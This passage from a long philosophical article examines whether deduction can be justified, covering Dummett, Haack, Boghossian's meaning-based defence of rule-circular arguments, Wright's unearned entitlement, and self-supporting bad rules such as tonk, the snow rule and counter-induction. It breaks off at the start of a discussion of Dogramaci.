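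A theory of meaning must therefore allow a statement to be true without anyone having recognised that it is. Dummett admits that a soundness proof alone does not explain how people gain knowledge by deduction, though he thinks it can be a basis for an explanation. Prawitz later took up this part of the project. His *To Explain Deduction* (2017) describes the deepest task in Dummett's essay as saying what gives a deduction its power to provide knowledge.

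### Haack's comparison with induction

In a 1976 paper with the same title as Dummett's essay, Susan Haack compares the familiar problem of justifying induction with the problem of justifying deduction.

| | An inductive argument for it | A deductive argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Induction** | is circular | would show too much, namely that induction never leads from truths to a falsehood |
| **Deduction** | would show too little, namely that deduction usually preserves truth | is circular |

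Philosophers have long rejected the argument that induction will work in future because it has worked in the past. Haack argues that if they reject it because it is circular, they should reject the truth-table argument for the same reason. Hardly anyone really doubts induction either, so if lack of doubt excuses the circularity of the truth-table argument, Dummett has to explain why it doesn't also excuse that of the inductive argument.

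I think the best reply on Dummett's behalf is to accept the parallel as far as circularity goes.

The argument from past success is a poor explanation for a different reason. It adds to the record of induction's successes without explaining what caused them. A real explanation would cite facts about the world. For example, metal bars expand when heated because of how their atoms move, so the bars physicists have tested are a good guide to the rest. Scientists learn such facts by induction, so this explanation is circular too, but on Dummett's principles the circularity is not a problem for someone who already trusts induction.

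The two explanations still differ in what they cover. The explanation of modus ponens rests on the meaning of "if" and so applies to every possible case, whereas the explanation about metal bars applies only where atoms behave as ours do. When it comes to persuading doubters, however, deduction may be the worse off of the two. A person who doubts induction can still follow a deductive argument, but a person who doubted all deduction could not follow any argument for it. Dummett replies that no such sceptic exists, and that there would be no reasoning with one. (Haack also describes an invalid rule whose users can argue for it in the same way, which is a separate and more serious difficulty.)

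### Boghossian's objection

Boghossian quotes Dummett's distinction and says he does not really understand what it would be to explain why a logical law is true. The only candidate he can think of is conventionalism, which at least tries to say where logical truth comes from. He rejects it because of Quine's objection that applying a general convention to particular cases requires logic. Boghossian suspects that any other attempt to explain logical truth would have the same problem.

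But people explain necessary truths without saying where necessary truth comes from. Schoolchildren used to check their multiplication by "casting out nines", which involves adding the digits of each number. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. This is a good explanation. It uses arithmetic to explain a rule of arithmetic, and it doesn't imply that arithmetic is a convention.

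Gullberg and Lindström defend explanatory justification along similar lines. On their account, we justify a deductive practice by saying what its purpose is and why people who follow it will achieve that purpose. If the purpose is to never go from true premises to a false conclusion, a soundness proof can show why the practice achieves it. The proof explains the success of a practice people follow, though they might have followed another that worked less well.

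Dummett opposed the idea that people can make logical laws valid by adopting them. He imagines an International Academy of Logic whose decrees everyone obeys. It restricts the rule for reasoning from "A or B", as some logicians have proposed for quantum mechanics. Someone then announces that either people stop cutting down the forests within a decade or humanity will die out by the end of the following century. We would know which inferences the Academy allowed, but Dummett thinks we would no longer know what we were saying, so we could not tell how alarmed to be. Logical words such as "or" also occur in promises, guesses and stories, where nobody is inferring anything, so a list of permitted inferences does not obviously give the meaning of those words.

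These replies show that explaining a logical law need not involve conventionalism, but they don't show that the explanation justifies belief in the law. The student who wonders why modus ponens works already believes that it does, and Dummett assumes in his account of explanation that she is right. If she had no justification before she read the proof, it is unclear how an argument that starts from her confidence could give her one. Gullberg and Lindström say only that explanatory arguments can "in some sense" justify what we already believe. Boghossian wants to know how anyone could be justified in believing that modus ponens is valid in the first place, so he needs a different account of what entitles people to use the rule.

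### Is the doubt a live one?

Dummett's distinction gives a practical test for circular arguments, which is whether the audience actually doubts the rule. Some people do doubt particular rules. Mathematicians argued over the Axiom of Choice, a principle for selecting one member from each of many sets, and intuitionists still dispute excluded middle. Both sides give reasons and, as Dummett observes, don't treat their disagreement as a difference in taste, like one over celery.

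A classical mathematician can't persuade an intuitionist to accept excluded middle with an argument that uses excluded middle. But the mathematician can use modus ponens to explain modus ponens to the intuitionist, because both of them accept it. In a real dispute, Dummett recommends that each side defend its laws with a theory of meaning and a proof that uses only laws the other side accepts. He doubts that this would convert anyone, since each side would reject the other's theory of meaning. But they would no longer find each other baffling, and they could start to argue about which theory is right.

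The test depends on what the audience doubts, not on whether the rule is valid, so two people who both trusted an invalid rule would pass it.

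## Boghossian's defence of rule-circular arguments

Boghossian argues that whether a rule-circular argument can justify its conclusion depends on the rule, regardless of the audience. A rule is meaning-constituting if a thinker must be disposed to follow it in order to mean what they do by a word such as "if". Boghossian holds that people are entitled to use such rules without first arguing for them, and so can use them in an argument that the rules are valid. He published this defence in *Knowledge of Logic* in 2001 and changed an important part of it in 2003.

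### The options he rejects

Boghossian reaches his view by elimination. He starts from the linking principle (LP), that a person can be entitled to reason by a logical rule only if the belief that the rule is truth-preserving, or valid, can be justified. LP does not require anyone to justify the belief before using the rule, and it leaves open whether the entitlement explains the justification or the other way round. A person could therefore be entitled to use modus ponens first and justify the belief in its validity afterwards. Before turning to rule-circular arguments, Boghossian considers four ways, apart from Quine's empirical account, to avoid the sceptical conclusion that nobody is entitled to use modus ponens.

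A faculty of rational insight would let people simply see that modus ponens is valid. In his half of *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a symposium with Timothy Williamson, Boghossian examines Laurence BonJour's determined attempt to explain this faculty. BonJour suggested that a thought about triangles has the property of triangularity present in it. But the thought that a triangle's angles add up to 320 degrees would also have triangularity present in it, so the presence of triangularity can't be what justifies the thought that they add up to 180.

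Other philosophers hold that some beliefs are reasonable by default, without support. Boghossian asks which beliefs these are. If they are the ones that all of a person's reasoning presupposes, then someone whose reasoning presupposed that some contradictions are true would be reasonable in believing it. If they are the ones that seem self-evident, Euclid's parallel postulate would have qualified for a very long time. He sees more promise in the idea that a belief is reasonable by default if having a certain concept requires holding it. However, people can reason perfectly well with "if" without having the concept of validity, so the belief that modus ponens is valid does not qualify. At most, having the concept "if" requires *inferring* by modus ponens.

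Perhaps "modus ponens is valid" states no fact, and so needs no justification. On this view, a person who calls an inference valid is expressing acceptance of norms that permit it. Boghossian objects that the norms have to be general, and that whether they permit a particular inference is then a question about what follows from them. The view was supposed to do without facts of that kind. (Crispin Wright later argued in *Logical Non-cognitivism* that philosophers should take a view of this family seriously.)

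Allan Gibbard's theory of rationality suggests treating the word "justified" in the same way. But a man might believe that a spaceship is following the comet Hale-Bopp and will carry him off, and his basic norms of evidence might support this belief. Boghossian can't see what right we would have to tell him to adopt our norms if there are no facts about which norms are correct. We could demand that he adopt them, but that wouldn't distinguish us from someone who was merely browbeating him.

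### Three problems for a rule-circular argument

Boghossian denies that people must know a rule is valid before they can learn anything by using it, but he accepts that a defender of rule-circular arguments must solve three problems.

Boghossian's defence of rule-circular arguments has to deal with three problems. The first is to explain what entitles people to use the rule. If they are entitled to use modus ponens only because they justifiably believe that it is valid, the truth-table argument depends on its own conclusion at line 3. The second problem is the sceptic, who will reject line 3 whatever we say. Boghossian has to explain how an argument that can't move the sceptic could still give anyone else a warrant. The third is the problem of bad company, which is that people could use rule-circular arguments to justify absurd rules unless such arguments are restricted in some way.

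### How meaning is meant to supply the entitlement

Something must make it the case that "if" means *if* and doesn't mean *and*. Boghossian thinks that the only plausible candidate is the word's role in inference. People make many inferences with "if", and a core group of them, which presumably includes modus ponens, fixes what it means. The word then stands for whatever logical concept makes those inferences truth-preserving, provided that there is exactly one. From this theory of meaning he draws a principle about entitlement:

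- **(L)** If a rule M is genuinely meaning-constituting for a thinker S, then S is entitled to infer by M, whether or not S has given an explicit justification for M.

His argument for (L) runs roughly as follows.

1. A thinker means *if* by "if" only because they are disposed to make certain inferences, including modus ponens.
2. Without that disposition, they could not have thoughts that contain the concept *if*. In particular, they could not believe or doubt that modus ponens is valid.
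3. Only thoughts, and steps from some thoughts to others, can be justified or unjustified. So without the disposition there would be nothing here to assess.
4. There is therefore no serious question whether the thinker is entitled to the disposition, and they may act on it before they have any argument for the rule.

The thinker doesn't have to know any of this. (L) requires only that modus ponens *be* meaning-constituting for them, which can be true of a five-year-old who has never thought about meaning.

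If (L) is right, the truth-table argument no longer depends on its own conclusion. At line 3 the reasoner uses modus ponens once, and (L) provides the entitlement to do so. In return the reasoner gets the much stronger conclusion that modus ponens preserves truth in every possible case. (Relying on a rule for only one step makes sense, Boghossian thinks, because philosophers do debate whether to restrict modus ponens in some arguments, such as those that take grains from a heap one at a time.) He states the condition in a further principle:

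- **(RC)** If M is genuinely meaning-constituting for S, then S's rule-circular argument for M gives S a warrant for believing that M is truth-preserving.

Boghossian also uses (RC) to answer the problem of bad company. A rule counts as meaning-constituting only if there is a meaning that makes it truth-preserving, so no invalid rule can qualify. This excludes the rules for "tonk", an invented connective that would let people infer anything from anything.

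But reasoners can't easily apply this restriction to themselves. Two people might give arguments that seem equally good to them, only one of which uses a meaning-constituting rule, and be unable to tell from the arguments which one it is. Boghossian also admits that he has no definitive account of what makes a rule meaning-constituting, and describes his paper as issuing "a large IOU" on this and other problems for the theory of meaning.

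### Warrants that cannot persuade a doubter

We might tell the sceptic that modus ponens is part of the meaning of "if", so anyone who rejects it is talking about something else. Boghossian points out that a shrewd sceptic would deny that it is part of the meaning. We would then have to argue that it is, and our argument would use modus ponens.

Dummett concluded that the argument's purpose is to explain the rule to people who don't doubt it, whereas Boghossian draws a conclusion about warrants. He thinks people are attracted to the principle of "the universal accessibility of reasons", according to which a genuine reason for a belief should have some force for anybody who understands it, whatever they believed before. He finds this thought in Thomas Nagel's *The Last Word* and suggests it explains why philosophers of knowledge put so much effort into refuting sceptics.

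Boghossian argues against the principle that a genuine warrant must be able to move a sceptic. He holds that we can't accept having no warrant at all for the basic laws of logic. Any warrant for them would have to come from reasoning that uses those same laws, and such reasoning can't move a person who doubts them. So some genuine warrants can't move a sceptic. He calls a reason "suasive" if it could rationally move someone who doubts the conclusion, and "non-suasive" otherwise. He thinks our reasons for believing in basic logic are non-suasive, and probably also our reasons for believing in other minds and in an external world.

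This allows for good reasons that persuade no doubter, but it does not help anyone recognise them, because bad reasons also fail to persuade doubters. Someone who reasoned by an invalid rule could defend it with a circular argument, find that nobody else was convinced, and call the argument non-suasive. Boghossian would have to appeal to (L) and (RC) to explain why this person was wrong.

### Blind but blameless inference

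In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian asks when an inference transfers the justification for its premises to its conclusion. In his example, he learns from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He then sees from a calendar that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing.

The validity of this inference isn't enough to justify his conclusion, because the person who guessed Fermat's Last Theorem also made a valid inference. But we can't require him to be able to know, by reflection alone, that his premises are a good reason for the conclusion, because he would have to use modus ponens again to work that out. So some inferences must justify their conclusions even though the reasoner can say nothing in their defence. Boghossian calls these inferences "blind", a word he borrows from Wittgenstein, and asks how they can be blameless.

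Gilbert Harman's answer is that people may keep whatever beliefs and methods they start with until they run into some conflict. Boghossian replies that we need logic to tell us what counts as a conflict. His own answer is still that making the inference is part of having a concept. However, he now sees that this can't be the whole answer, because of terms like these:

| Term | How to apply it | What to conclude from it |
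|---|---|---|
| aqua | from "x is water" to "x is aqua" | from "x is aqua" to "x is H₂O" |
| flurg | from "x is an elliptical equation" to "x is flurg" | from "x is flurg" to "x can be correlated with a modular form" |
| boche | from "x is German" to "x is boche" | from "x is boche" to "x is cruel" |

The rules for "aqua" and "flurg" never lead from truths to a falsehood. But someone who made up the word "flurg" and followed its rules would immediately reach the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a very hard result that Andrew Wiles partly proved while proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Schechter and Enoch (2006) observe in *Meaning and Justification* that if making up the word were enough to justify the inference, mathematics and science would have been much easier than they are.

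"Boche", an old insult for Germans, raises a different difficulty. In 2001 Boghossian held that if no meaning would make a word's rules truth-preserving, those rules don't give the word a meaning. By 2003 he found it hard to believe that racists who use such words fail to express complete thoughts.

Boghossian's new diagnosis is that these concepts are defective. Nobody can have the concept *aqua* without believing that there is such a stuff, and a concept shouldn't settle in advance whether anything falls under it. To understand the word "neutrino", by contrast, a person has to accept only that *if* anything fits the theory of neutrinos, then neutrinos do, so a physicist can understand the word and deny that neutrinos exist. A concept is defective when it could have been made conditional in this way but wasn't. The concept *if* could not have been, since a thinker would already need it to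 make anything conditional, so nobody is to blame for using it unconditionally. Boghossian concludes that people are entitled to any rule they must follow to have a non-defective concept, and that modus ponens is such a rule.

The revision creates a problem that Boghossian does not discuss. (RC) kept out invalid rules because a meaning-constituting rule had to be truth-preserving. After the revision, "boche" has meaning-constituting rules that lead to falsehoods, and we can object to them only because the concept is defective. But a concept is defective when people are to blame for using it, and people can make mistakes blamelessly, so the revised account does not guarantee that a blameless rule is valid. He leaves open whether an inference has to be valid to pass on justification.

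The revised account also concerns the entitlement to infer, and barely addresses the belief that modus ponens is valid. Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, argues that being justified in inferring by a rule is worthless to people who can't also justify the claim that the inference is valid. Boghossian's own linking principle seems to commit him to something similar.

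### Experts who reject modus ponens

In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, Williamson argues against the claim that people must make certain inferences to have a concept. Smokrovic recounts some of his cases. Peter, an imaginary man, understands the sentence "every vixen is a female fox" but doesn't assent to it, because he believes that there are no vixens. Vann McGee, a real logician, rejects modus ponens because he thinks he has found counterexamples to it. It would be absurd to say that McGee doesn't know what "if" means, so following the rule doesn't seem necessary for understanding the word.

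Boghossian answers that understanding requires only a disposition to infer, which a theory can override. On this view, McGee is still disposed to infer "Q" whenever he accepts "P" and "if P, then Q", but he holds back because of his theory. In *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012), Boghossian also answers Paolo Casalegno, who had imagined people who understand a logical word but cannot make the inference at all. Besson rejects the whole approach in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions* (2010), arguing that understanding a logical word does not fundamentally consist in dispositions to infer.

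Even if Boghossian is right about dispositions, Williamson thinks that falling back on them undermines his explanation of why the inference is blameless. People were supposed to be blameless because they could not consider the inference without being willing to make it, and so had no choice. If McGee can consider it and decline to make it, so can anyone else, and the blamelessness of those who do make it needs another explanation.

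Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, thinks that both men assumed too tight a link between understanding and use. On his view, to grasp a concept is to know how to use it properly, and a person can know this without being inclined to use it. Most people, for example, understand racist insults but refuse to use them. But speakers who want to cooperate should use words properly unless they have a reason not to. People who infer by modus ponens are using "if" as its meaning requires, and McGee needs a reason for not doing the same.

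This is a good reply to Williamson, because it lets experts reject a rule and still explains why everyone else is blameless in following it. However, it makes modus ponens proper much as driving on the left is proper in Britain. If a community had attached a bad rule to some word, its members would have the same default duty to each other to follow the rule.

### Does meaning do the explaining?

Schechter and Enoch grant, for the sake of argument, that people are justified in using the rules built into non-defective concepts. They object that this doesn't explain why people are justified in using modus ponens but would not be justified in affirming the consequent, or in always inferring to the third worst explanation. To get from the meaning of "if" to a justification, Boghossian has to assume that it is wrong to close off a question one could have left open, that nobody is to blame for what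 they could not avoid, and that a blameless way of forming beliefs is justified. None of these principles is about meaning. The theory of meaning only shows that they apply to modus ponens, much as a birth certificate shows that a law about minors applies to somebody.

One could answer that every explanation combines general principles with particular facts, and that the important fact here is about meaning. But the same principles would presumably also apply to habits of thought that people can't avoid for other reasons, such as trusting their memories and inferring the best explanation of a set of clues. Schechter and Enoch can't find a concept whose possession requires either habit. Someone can have the concept of an explanation without being disposed to believe the best one, and small children rely on memory before they have the concept of the past. If something else justifies our use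 of memory, it may well justify our use of modus ponens too.

Boghossian restricts *Blind Reasoning* to deductive inference and leaves open how far his answer extends. He has since become less confident that meaning can explain all a priori knowledge. According to Wright, he now gives intuition a role in our knowledge of basic moral principles and principles of rationality, though he once called it a name for the mystery. There is no guarantee that every basic method has the same justification.

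A more damaging objection is that people are sometimes required to use modus ponens, and Boghossian's account doesn't explain why. Suppose a night porter believes that the alarm is ringing, and that if it is ringing, there is a fire. It would be a failure of reasoning for the porter not to conclude that there is a fire. Boghossian's account implies only that the porter is blameless in having the concept *if*, and therefore blameless in using modus ponens. Schechter and Enoch consider the reply that having the concept includes being required to draw such conclusions. They answer that this explains one fact about what people ought to believe by assuming another that is very close to it.

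Wright has a related worry that showing an inference isn't irresponsible doesn't show that it gives the reasoner a reason to believe the conclusion. He also wonders about animals. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus was said to have described a dog that came to a fork with three paths, sniffed at two of them, and ran down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have extended its knowledge by ruling out alternatives. If its entitlement to do so came from having a logical concept, we would have to credit it with the concept *or*.

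### Whether warrant reaches the conclusion

A valid argument can have warranted premises and still provide no new warrant for its conclusion. For example, a traveller looks at a station clock, decides that it is ten o'clock, notices that the clock shows ten, and infers that the clock is right. The inference is valid and both premises may be true, but the traveller had to trust the clock to get the first premise, so the argument gives no new reason to trust it. Philosophers call this a failure of transmission, because the warrant for the premises doesn't carry over to the conclusion.

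Ebert (2005), in *Transmission of warrant-failure and the notion of epistemic analyticity*, finds this fault in an argument that Boghossian published in the 1990s. For the word "and", the argument runs:

1. If "and" means what it does, then the rule from "P and Q" to "P" is valid.
2. "And" means what it does.
3. So the rule from "P and Q" to "P" is valid.

This argument uses modus ponens to reach a conclusion about a different rule, so it isn't rule-circular. A defence of rule-circularity therefore can't answer Ebert's objection to it.

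Ebert imagines a friend who assures him that both premises are true of some rule written in Chinese. Ebert could then conclude that the rule is valid without knowing what it says. To gain knowledge of logic from the argument, a reasoner must also understand the rule in line 3. But on Boghossian's theory, anyone who understands such a rule is already justified in accepting it, so the reasoner must have the warrant before the argument can provide it.

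One could reply that understanding only makes a warrant available, and that people acquire the warrant by going through the argument. Ebert thinks this concedes too much, since understanding was supposed to provide the justification. Baker, in *Boghossian's Implicit Definition Template*, is more sympathetic to the reply but finds a subtler fault in line 2.

A word can seem meaningful but have no meaning because its rules are incoherent. This happened to Frege, whose axiom about the extensions of concepts led to a contradiction he had not noticed. When people say that "and" means what it does, they rely on its seeming to mean something. That is reasonable only if they may assume without argument that some meaning makes the rules for "and" valid. But line 3 is supposed to establish that those rules are valid, so line 2 depends on line 3 and can't support it.

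Baker adds that by 2003 Boghossian could no longer use this argument for basic logical words, since words like "boche" had convinced him that line 1 could fail. In *Epistemic Analyticity*, Boghossian (2003) distinguishes two ways in which meaning might produce an entitlement. A thinker might infer from facts about meaning that a rule is valid, or the entitlement might come with having the concept. The entitlement in (L) survives the objection because Ebert and Baker attack an inference, and (L) doesn't depend on one.

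The truth-table argument *is* an inference, though, and a similar worry applies to its premise. Line 2 relies on the table's second row, which makes "if P, then Q" false when P is true and Q is false. On Boghossian's theory, "if" has whatever table makes its meaning-constituting inferences truth-preserving. Someone who accepted the row only because modus ponens would otherwise fail would gain no new warrant from the argument. Someone else might accept it after noticing that when it rains and the family goes out, everyone agrees that "if it rains, we stay in" was false. That person has independent evidence for the premise, and the argument could give them a new reason.

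### Wright's unearned entitlement

All these accounts allow people to take something for granted. In 2004 Wright proposed that people may trust their basic rules without having earned the right to. Baker draws on that proposal to argue that all inquiry requires words governed by rules, and that relying on them involves an unavoidable risk. If people need a rule for their inquiries, have taken no unnecessary risks in adopting it, and have no particular reason to doubt it, they are entitled to presume that it is in order. Wright treats perception similarly, holding that the mere possibility of an illusion does not oblige people to prove that their eyes are working before they believe what they see.

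This entitlement doesn't depend on a theory of meaning, so it doesn't need the one Boghossian has yet to supply. It also allows an argument for modus ponens that needs no truth table. Suppose that P, and that if P, then Q. Q follows by modus ponens. So, dropping the supposition, if P and "if P, then Q" are both true, then Q is true. No premises remain at the end, so the reasoner takes only the rules on trust, and no premise's warrant can depend on the conclusion.

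It is difficult to say what people may take on trust and what they have to check. Wright calls something a "lemma" if a reasoner needs independent assurance of it before the evidence counts, and a "prop" if it is enough that it holds and the reasoner doesn't doubt it. Somebody who sees one red volume of *Who's Who* can't conclude that all the recent volumes are red without some reason to think that this one is typical, so its typicality is a lemma. But somebody who turns a paper square through 45 degrees, and sees that it is now a diamond, can conclude that all squares are diamonds without testing any more. Here, typicality is a prop. If the validity of modus ponens is a prop, people can reason by the rule before they have any argument for it, whereas if it is a lemma, they can never start using it. Wright believes that nobody yet knows how to distinguish props from lemmas in general.

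Schechter and Enoch offer a similar account, on which people are justified in using a basic method because it is indispensable to some project that reason requires them to pursue. Their account could cover memory and inference to the best explanation as well as modus ponens. Because the project is required, the account might also explain why the night porter has to conclude that there is a fire.

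Neither account implies that the rules people trust are valid. A traveller with only one map may be right to follow it, but the lack of another map is no evidence that it is accurate. Wright's entitlement lasts until there is some reason for doubt, so it matters a great deal whether people who rely on a bad rule would ever discover such a reason.

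## Bad rules that pass their own test

People who reason by a bad rule can often use it to argue that it is valid, which is the basis of the bad company objection. Philosophers' examples of such rules fail in different ways, so a defence that deals with one may not deal with the others.

### Tonk

The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" in 1960 to attack the idea that rules of inference are enough to give a logical word its meaning. The idea is attractive for "and". Someone who knows that P and Q together yield "P and Q", and that "P and Q" yields each of them, seems to know everything there is to know about the word. Prior gave "tonk" two rules of the same kind:

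- **Introduction:** from P, infer "P tonk Q".
- **Elimination:** from "P tonk Q", infer Q.

Oxton (2018) points out in *Skeptics and Unruly Connectives* that neither rule is strange by itself. "Or" has an introduction rule like tonk's, and "and" has an elimination rule like tonk's. But together, tonk's two rules let people infer anything from anything. From "grass is green" they can infer "grass is green tonk the moon is hollow", and from that they can infer "the moon is hollow".

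Crispin Wright showed how someone who already reasons with "tonk" could defend the introduction rule. His derivation, which Boghossian prints, goes like this:

1. "P tonk Q" is true exactly when "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (This gives the meaning of "tonk".)
2. Suppose P.
3. Then "P" is true.
4. So "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. **(This step uses tonk introduction.)**
5. So, by line 1, "P tonk Q" is true.
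6. So P tonk Q.
7. So, dropping the supposition, if P, then P tonk Q.

A similar derivation supports the elimination rule. The reasoner supposes "P tonk Q", uses line 1 to derive "'P' is true tonk 'Q' is true", and then eliminates "tonk" to derive "'Q' is true".

Line 1 looks respectable, because textbooks explain "and" in the same way. Dummett would dismiss it as programmatic. People who use "tonk" don't even need the derivation. They can go straight from "grass is green" to "the rules for 'tonk' are valid", or to "the rules for 'tonk' are invalid". (An inconsistent formal system can prove its own consistency for much the same reason.)

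### The snow rule

Another of Boghossian's examples, which comes from Marcus Giaquinto, contains no invented word. The rule is to infer from any statement P that all snow is white. Its followers can argue for it as follows.

1. Suppose P.
2. Then all snow is white. **(This step uses the snow rule.)**
3. So, dropping the supposition, if P, then all snow is white.
4. P could have been any statement. So the snow rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

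The rule is invalid because snow could be some other colour, and algae do turn some mountain snow pink. Yet its followers have one fixed opinion about snow and can otherwise reason like everybody else, so they are much better off than people who use "tonk".

The argument doesn't depend on the example about snow. Putting the premises of any rule in line 1 and its conclusion in line 2 gives an argument for that rule. Wright's argument for modus ponens without a truth table has exactly this form. So anyone who is allowed to use a rule under a supposition, and then generalise, can construct such an argument for it, whether or not the rule is valid.

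Followers of the snow rule will also find it hard to discover a counterexample by thinking. If one of them tries to imagine a possible world with pink snow, they will apply the rule within that supposition and infer that all the snow in that world is white. This contradicts the description, so they will conclude that no such world is possible.

### Affirming the consequent

A defender might hope that bad rules fare worse when the argument has to start from a real truth table. Haack showed in 1976 that they need not. Her example was affirming the consequent, which she called "modus morons", and the argument for it runs:

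1. Suppose that "if P, then Q" is true and that Q is true.
2. Then, if "if P, then Q" is true, Q is true. (Both parts of this sentence are true, by line 1.)
3. By the truth table, if P is true, then, if "if P, then Q" is true, Q is true.
4. So P is true. **(This step affirms the consequent.)**

Line 3 has the form "if A, then B", where B is the whole of line 2. The reasoner has B and concludes A. Everything before that step is correct. Line 3 relies on the row of the table where P is true and Q is false, as does the argument for modus ponens. If that row were different, both arguments would fail. The argument for the bad rule therefore seems to meet Dummett's requirement that a worthwhile explanation could have failed.

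The reasoner could not have failed, because anyone who accepts the truth table and affirms the consequent can prove anything. For example, they can prove that the moon is hollow. The truth table makes an "if" sentence true whenever its second part is true. Grass is green, so the sentence "If the moon is hollow, grass is green" is true. From that sentence and the fact that grass is green, the reasoner can affirm the consequent and conclude that the moon is hollow.

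Real people affirm the consequent more selectively than this, and they may often reach true conclusions that way. A doctor who infers that a child has measles because the child has a rash that measles causes will often be right. Pruss (2012) observes that modus ponens could be valid, and affirming the consequent invalid, without modus ponens being the more effective way to reach the truth. This is possible because people reason from false beliefs as well as true ones.

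### Counter-induction

The philosopher Max Black introduced counter-induction into the debate about justifying induction. Its followers expect whatever has happened regularly so far not to happen next time. If bread has always nourished them, they expect the next loaf to be no good. Naturally they are usually wrong, and they can turn this to their advantage:

1. Counter-induction has nearly always failed so far.
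2. What has nearly always happened so far will not happen next time. **(This is the rule itself.)**
3. So counter-induction will succeed next time.

Each time the rule fails, they have more reason to keep using it. They would have reason to stop only if the rule began to work, because they would then have to expect it to stop working.

Counter-induction therefore supports itself only when it has a bad record, while induction needs a good one. In a world where every pattern soon broke down, inductive reasoners would have grounds to distrust induction. In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton finds it implausible that we could use induction to evaluate claims about the world but not to evaluate methods. The difference between a good record and a bad one is real, but it will persuade only people who already count a good record in a method's favor.

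Black also noticed that followers of both methods revise their estimates as new samples come in, so responsiveness to evidence doesn't distinguish them. Requiring consistency rules out some versions of counter-induction. One such version estimates a proportion by subtracting the observed proportion from one. If the balls drawn from an urn are a third red, a third yellow and a third blue, its follower must estimate that each colour makes up two thirds of all the balls. But philosophers have also constructed consistent versions.

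So not every rule passes every test of this kind. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, makes the same point about deduction. He allows that other systems of logic can justify themselves too, but the rules of classical logic do not justify the rules of every rival system, or even themselves once further axioms are added. Failing a test can therefore be informative, even though an invalid rule can pass.

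### Three filters

Philosophers have proposed ways to keep the bad rules out. Boghossian's, which he builds into (RC), is that the rule must be meaning-constituting.

Another is harmony, an idea that Dummett and Prawitz developed from the work of the logician Gerhard Gentzen. The elimination rule for a word should let people infer no more than the introduction rule required them to have already. "And" is in harmony, because anyone who introduced "P and Q" already had both P and Q. "Tonk" is not, because people can introduce "P tonk Q" from P alone and then infer Q.

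In his 1962 reply to Prior, Nuel Belnap required that adding a word to a language be a conservative extension, meaning that the word's rules don't let people prove anything new that can be stated without it. "Tonk" fails because its rules let people infer "the moon is hollow" from "grass is green", and neither sentence contains "tonk".

A person who reasons well and applies these filters from outside will get roughly these results:

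| | Meaning-constituting | Harmony | Conservative extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tonk** | fails | fails | fails |
| **Snow rule** | fails | fails, if it counts as an introduction rule for "all" | fails, if we start from ordinary logic |
| **Affirming the consequent** | fails, if "if" has its ordinary meaning | fails as an elimination rule for "if" | fails, if we start from ordinary logic |
| **Counter-induction** | fails, but so does induction | does not apply | fails, but so does induction |

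Boghossian rejects "tonk" because no truth table fits it. When P is true and Q is false, the introduction rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. The snow rule allows "all snow is white" to be inferred from anything, and he rejects it because that is obviously not part of the meaning of "all".

Followers of the bad rules may not get these results. Suppose someone affirms the consequent and accepts Haack's argument that doing so preserves truth. Boghossian tells them that if a rule is meaning-constituting, it preserves truth, which is correct on his theory. They reply that their rule preserves truth, so it is meaning-constituting. This reply misapplies the filter by affirming the consequent, but they have no reason to suspect a mistake because they accept that rule.

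It can also be unclear whether such a person has a bad rule at all. Someone who uses "if" with both modus ponens and affirming the consequent might mean "if and only if", which would make both rules valid. Their mistake would then be accepting the premise "if today is Sunday, the library is shut", since the library also shuts on public holidays. To tell a bad rule from an unusual meaning, we would have to know which inferences fix the meaning of "if".

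Harmony is easier to check, because it depends on the form of proofs. A person who uses "tonk" could write out the proof that the moon is hollow and see that Q is introduced without support. But they could also use "tonk" to infer that its rules are in harmony. They would then have two conflicting verdicts and need a reason to prefer the one that counts against "tonk".

Harmonious rules can still lead to a contradiction. One rule lets us infer "a belongs to the class of Fs" from "a is F", and another lets us infer the reverse. The two are in harmony because the second recovers exactly what the first started from. But they imply that the class of all classes that don't belong to themselves belongs to itself if and only if it doesn't, which is the contradiction Bertrand Russell found in Frege's system. Harmony may also exclude too much. Dummett used it to argue against the classical rules for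 "not", which most mathematicians accept.

Belnap's filter compares what people can prove with a new word and without it, so it depends on a stock of rules they already accept. It doesn't test whether those rules are any good. If people started without modus ponens, adding it would let them prove new things, so modus ponens would fail. If their stock already contained "tonk", every new word would pass, because they could already prove everything.

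None of this refutes (RC), which requires only that the rule *be* meaning-constituting. If Boghossian's theory of meaning is right, the person who affirms the consequent has no warrant for believing in the rule, however convincing they find their argument. But (RC) gives them no way to discover the mistake.

### Trying the rule on cases

People can also compare a rule's conclusions with what they find out in other ways. Huber uses such comparisons to argue that deduction has an inductive justification. Among the inferences we have been able to check, those that follow classical logic have never had true premises and a false conclusion. For every rule we have tested and know to go beyond classical logic, we have found a counterexample. By induction, he concludes that all the classical rules preserve truth in the actual world, and no others do. He restricts the comparison to rules stated in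 ordinary logical vocabulary, so it does not cover "tonk".

This method gives followers of bad rules a better chance of discovering their mistake. Someone who affirms the consequent will one day find the library shut on a Wednesday and can check a calendar. They might decide that the calendar is wrong, but they can't do that every time. Someone who uses "tonk" will soon have to believe things that are plainly false, and a follower of the snow rule may see pink snow. The counter-inductivist is the exception, because they can record every failure accurately and still expect the rule to succeed next time.

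People can check these conclusions because they can see a calendar or a patch of snow without using the rule. Where they have no such check, they may keep using a bad rule indefinitely. Huber acknowledges that his justification shows only that the classical rules actually preserve truth, not that they must.

### Dogramaci's argument from statistical inference

Dogramaci thinks that even the argument for modus ponens fails to justify its conclusion. He objects to the last step, where the reasoner generalizes from one arbitrary case to all cases. He doesn't object to using modus ponens before one has any view about its validity.

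He imagines a woman called Sasha, who reasons both by modus ponens and by statistical inference, the 99.999% rule that is reasonable to use but invalid. She tests whether the two rules are valid by considering different interpretations of the non-logical words, while keeping the ordinary meanings of "if" and "99.999% of". She has not yet thought of Ringo Starr or any other counterexample to statistical inference.

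| Step | Argument MP | Argument SI |
|---|---|---|
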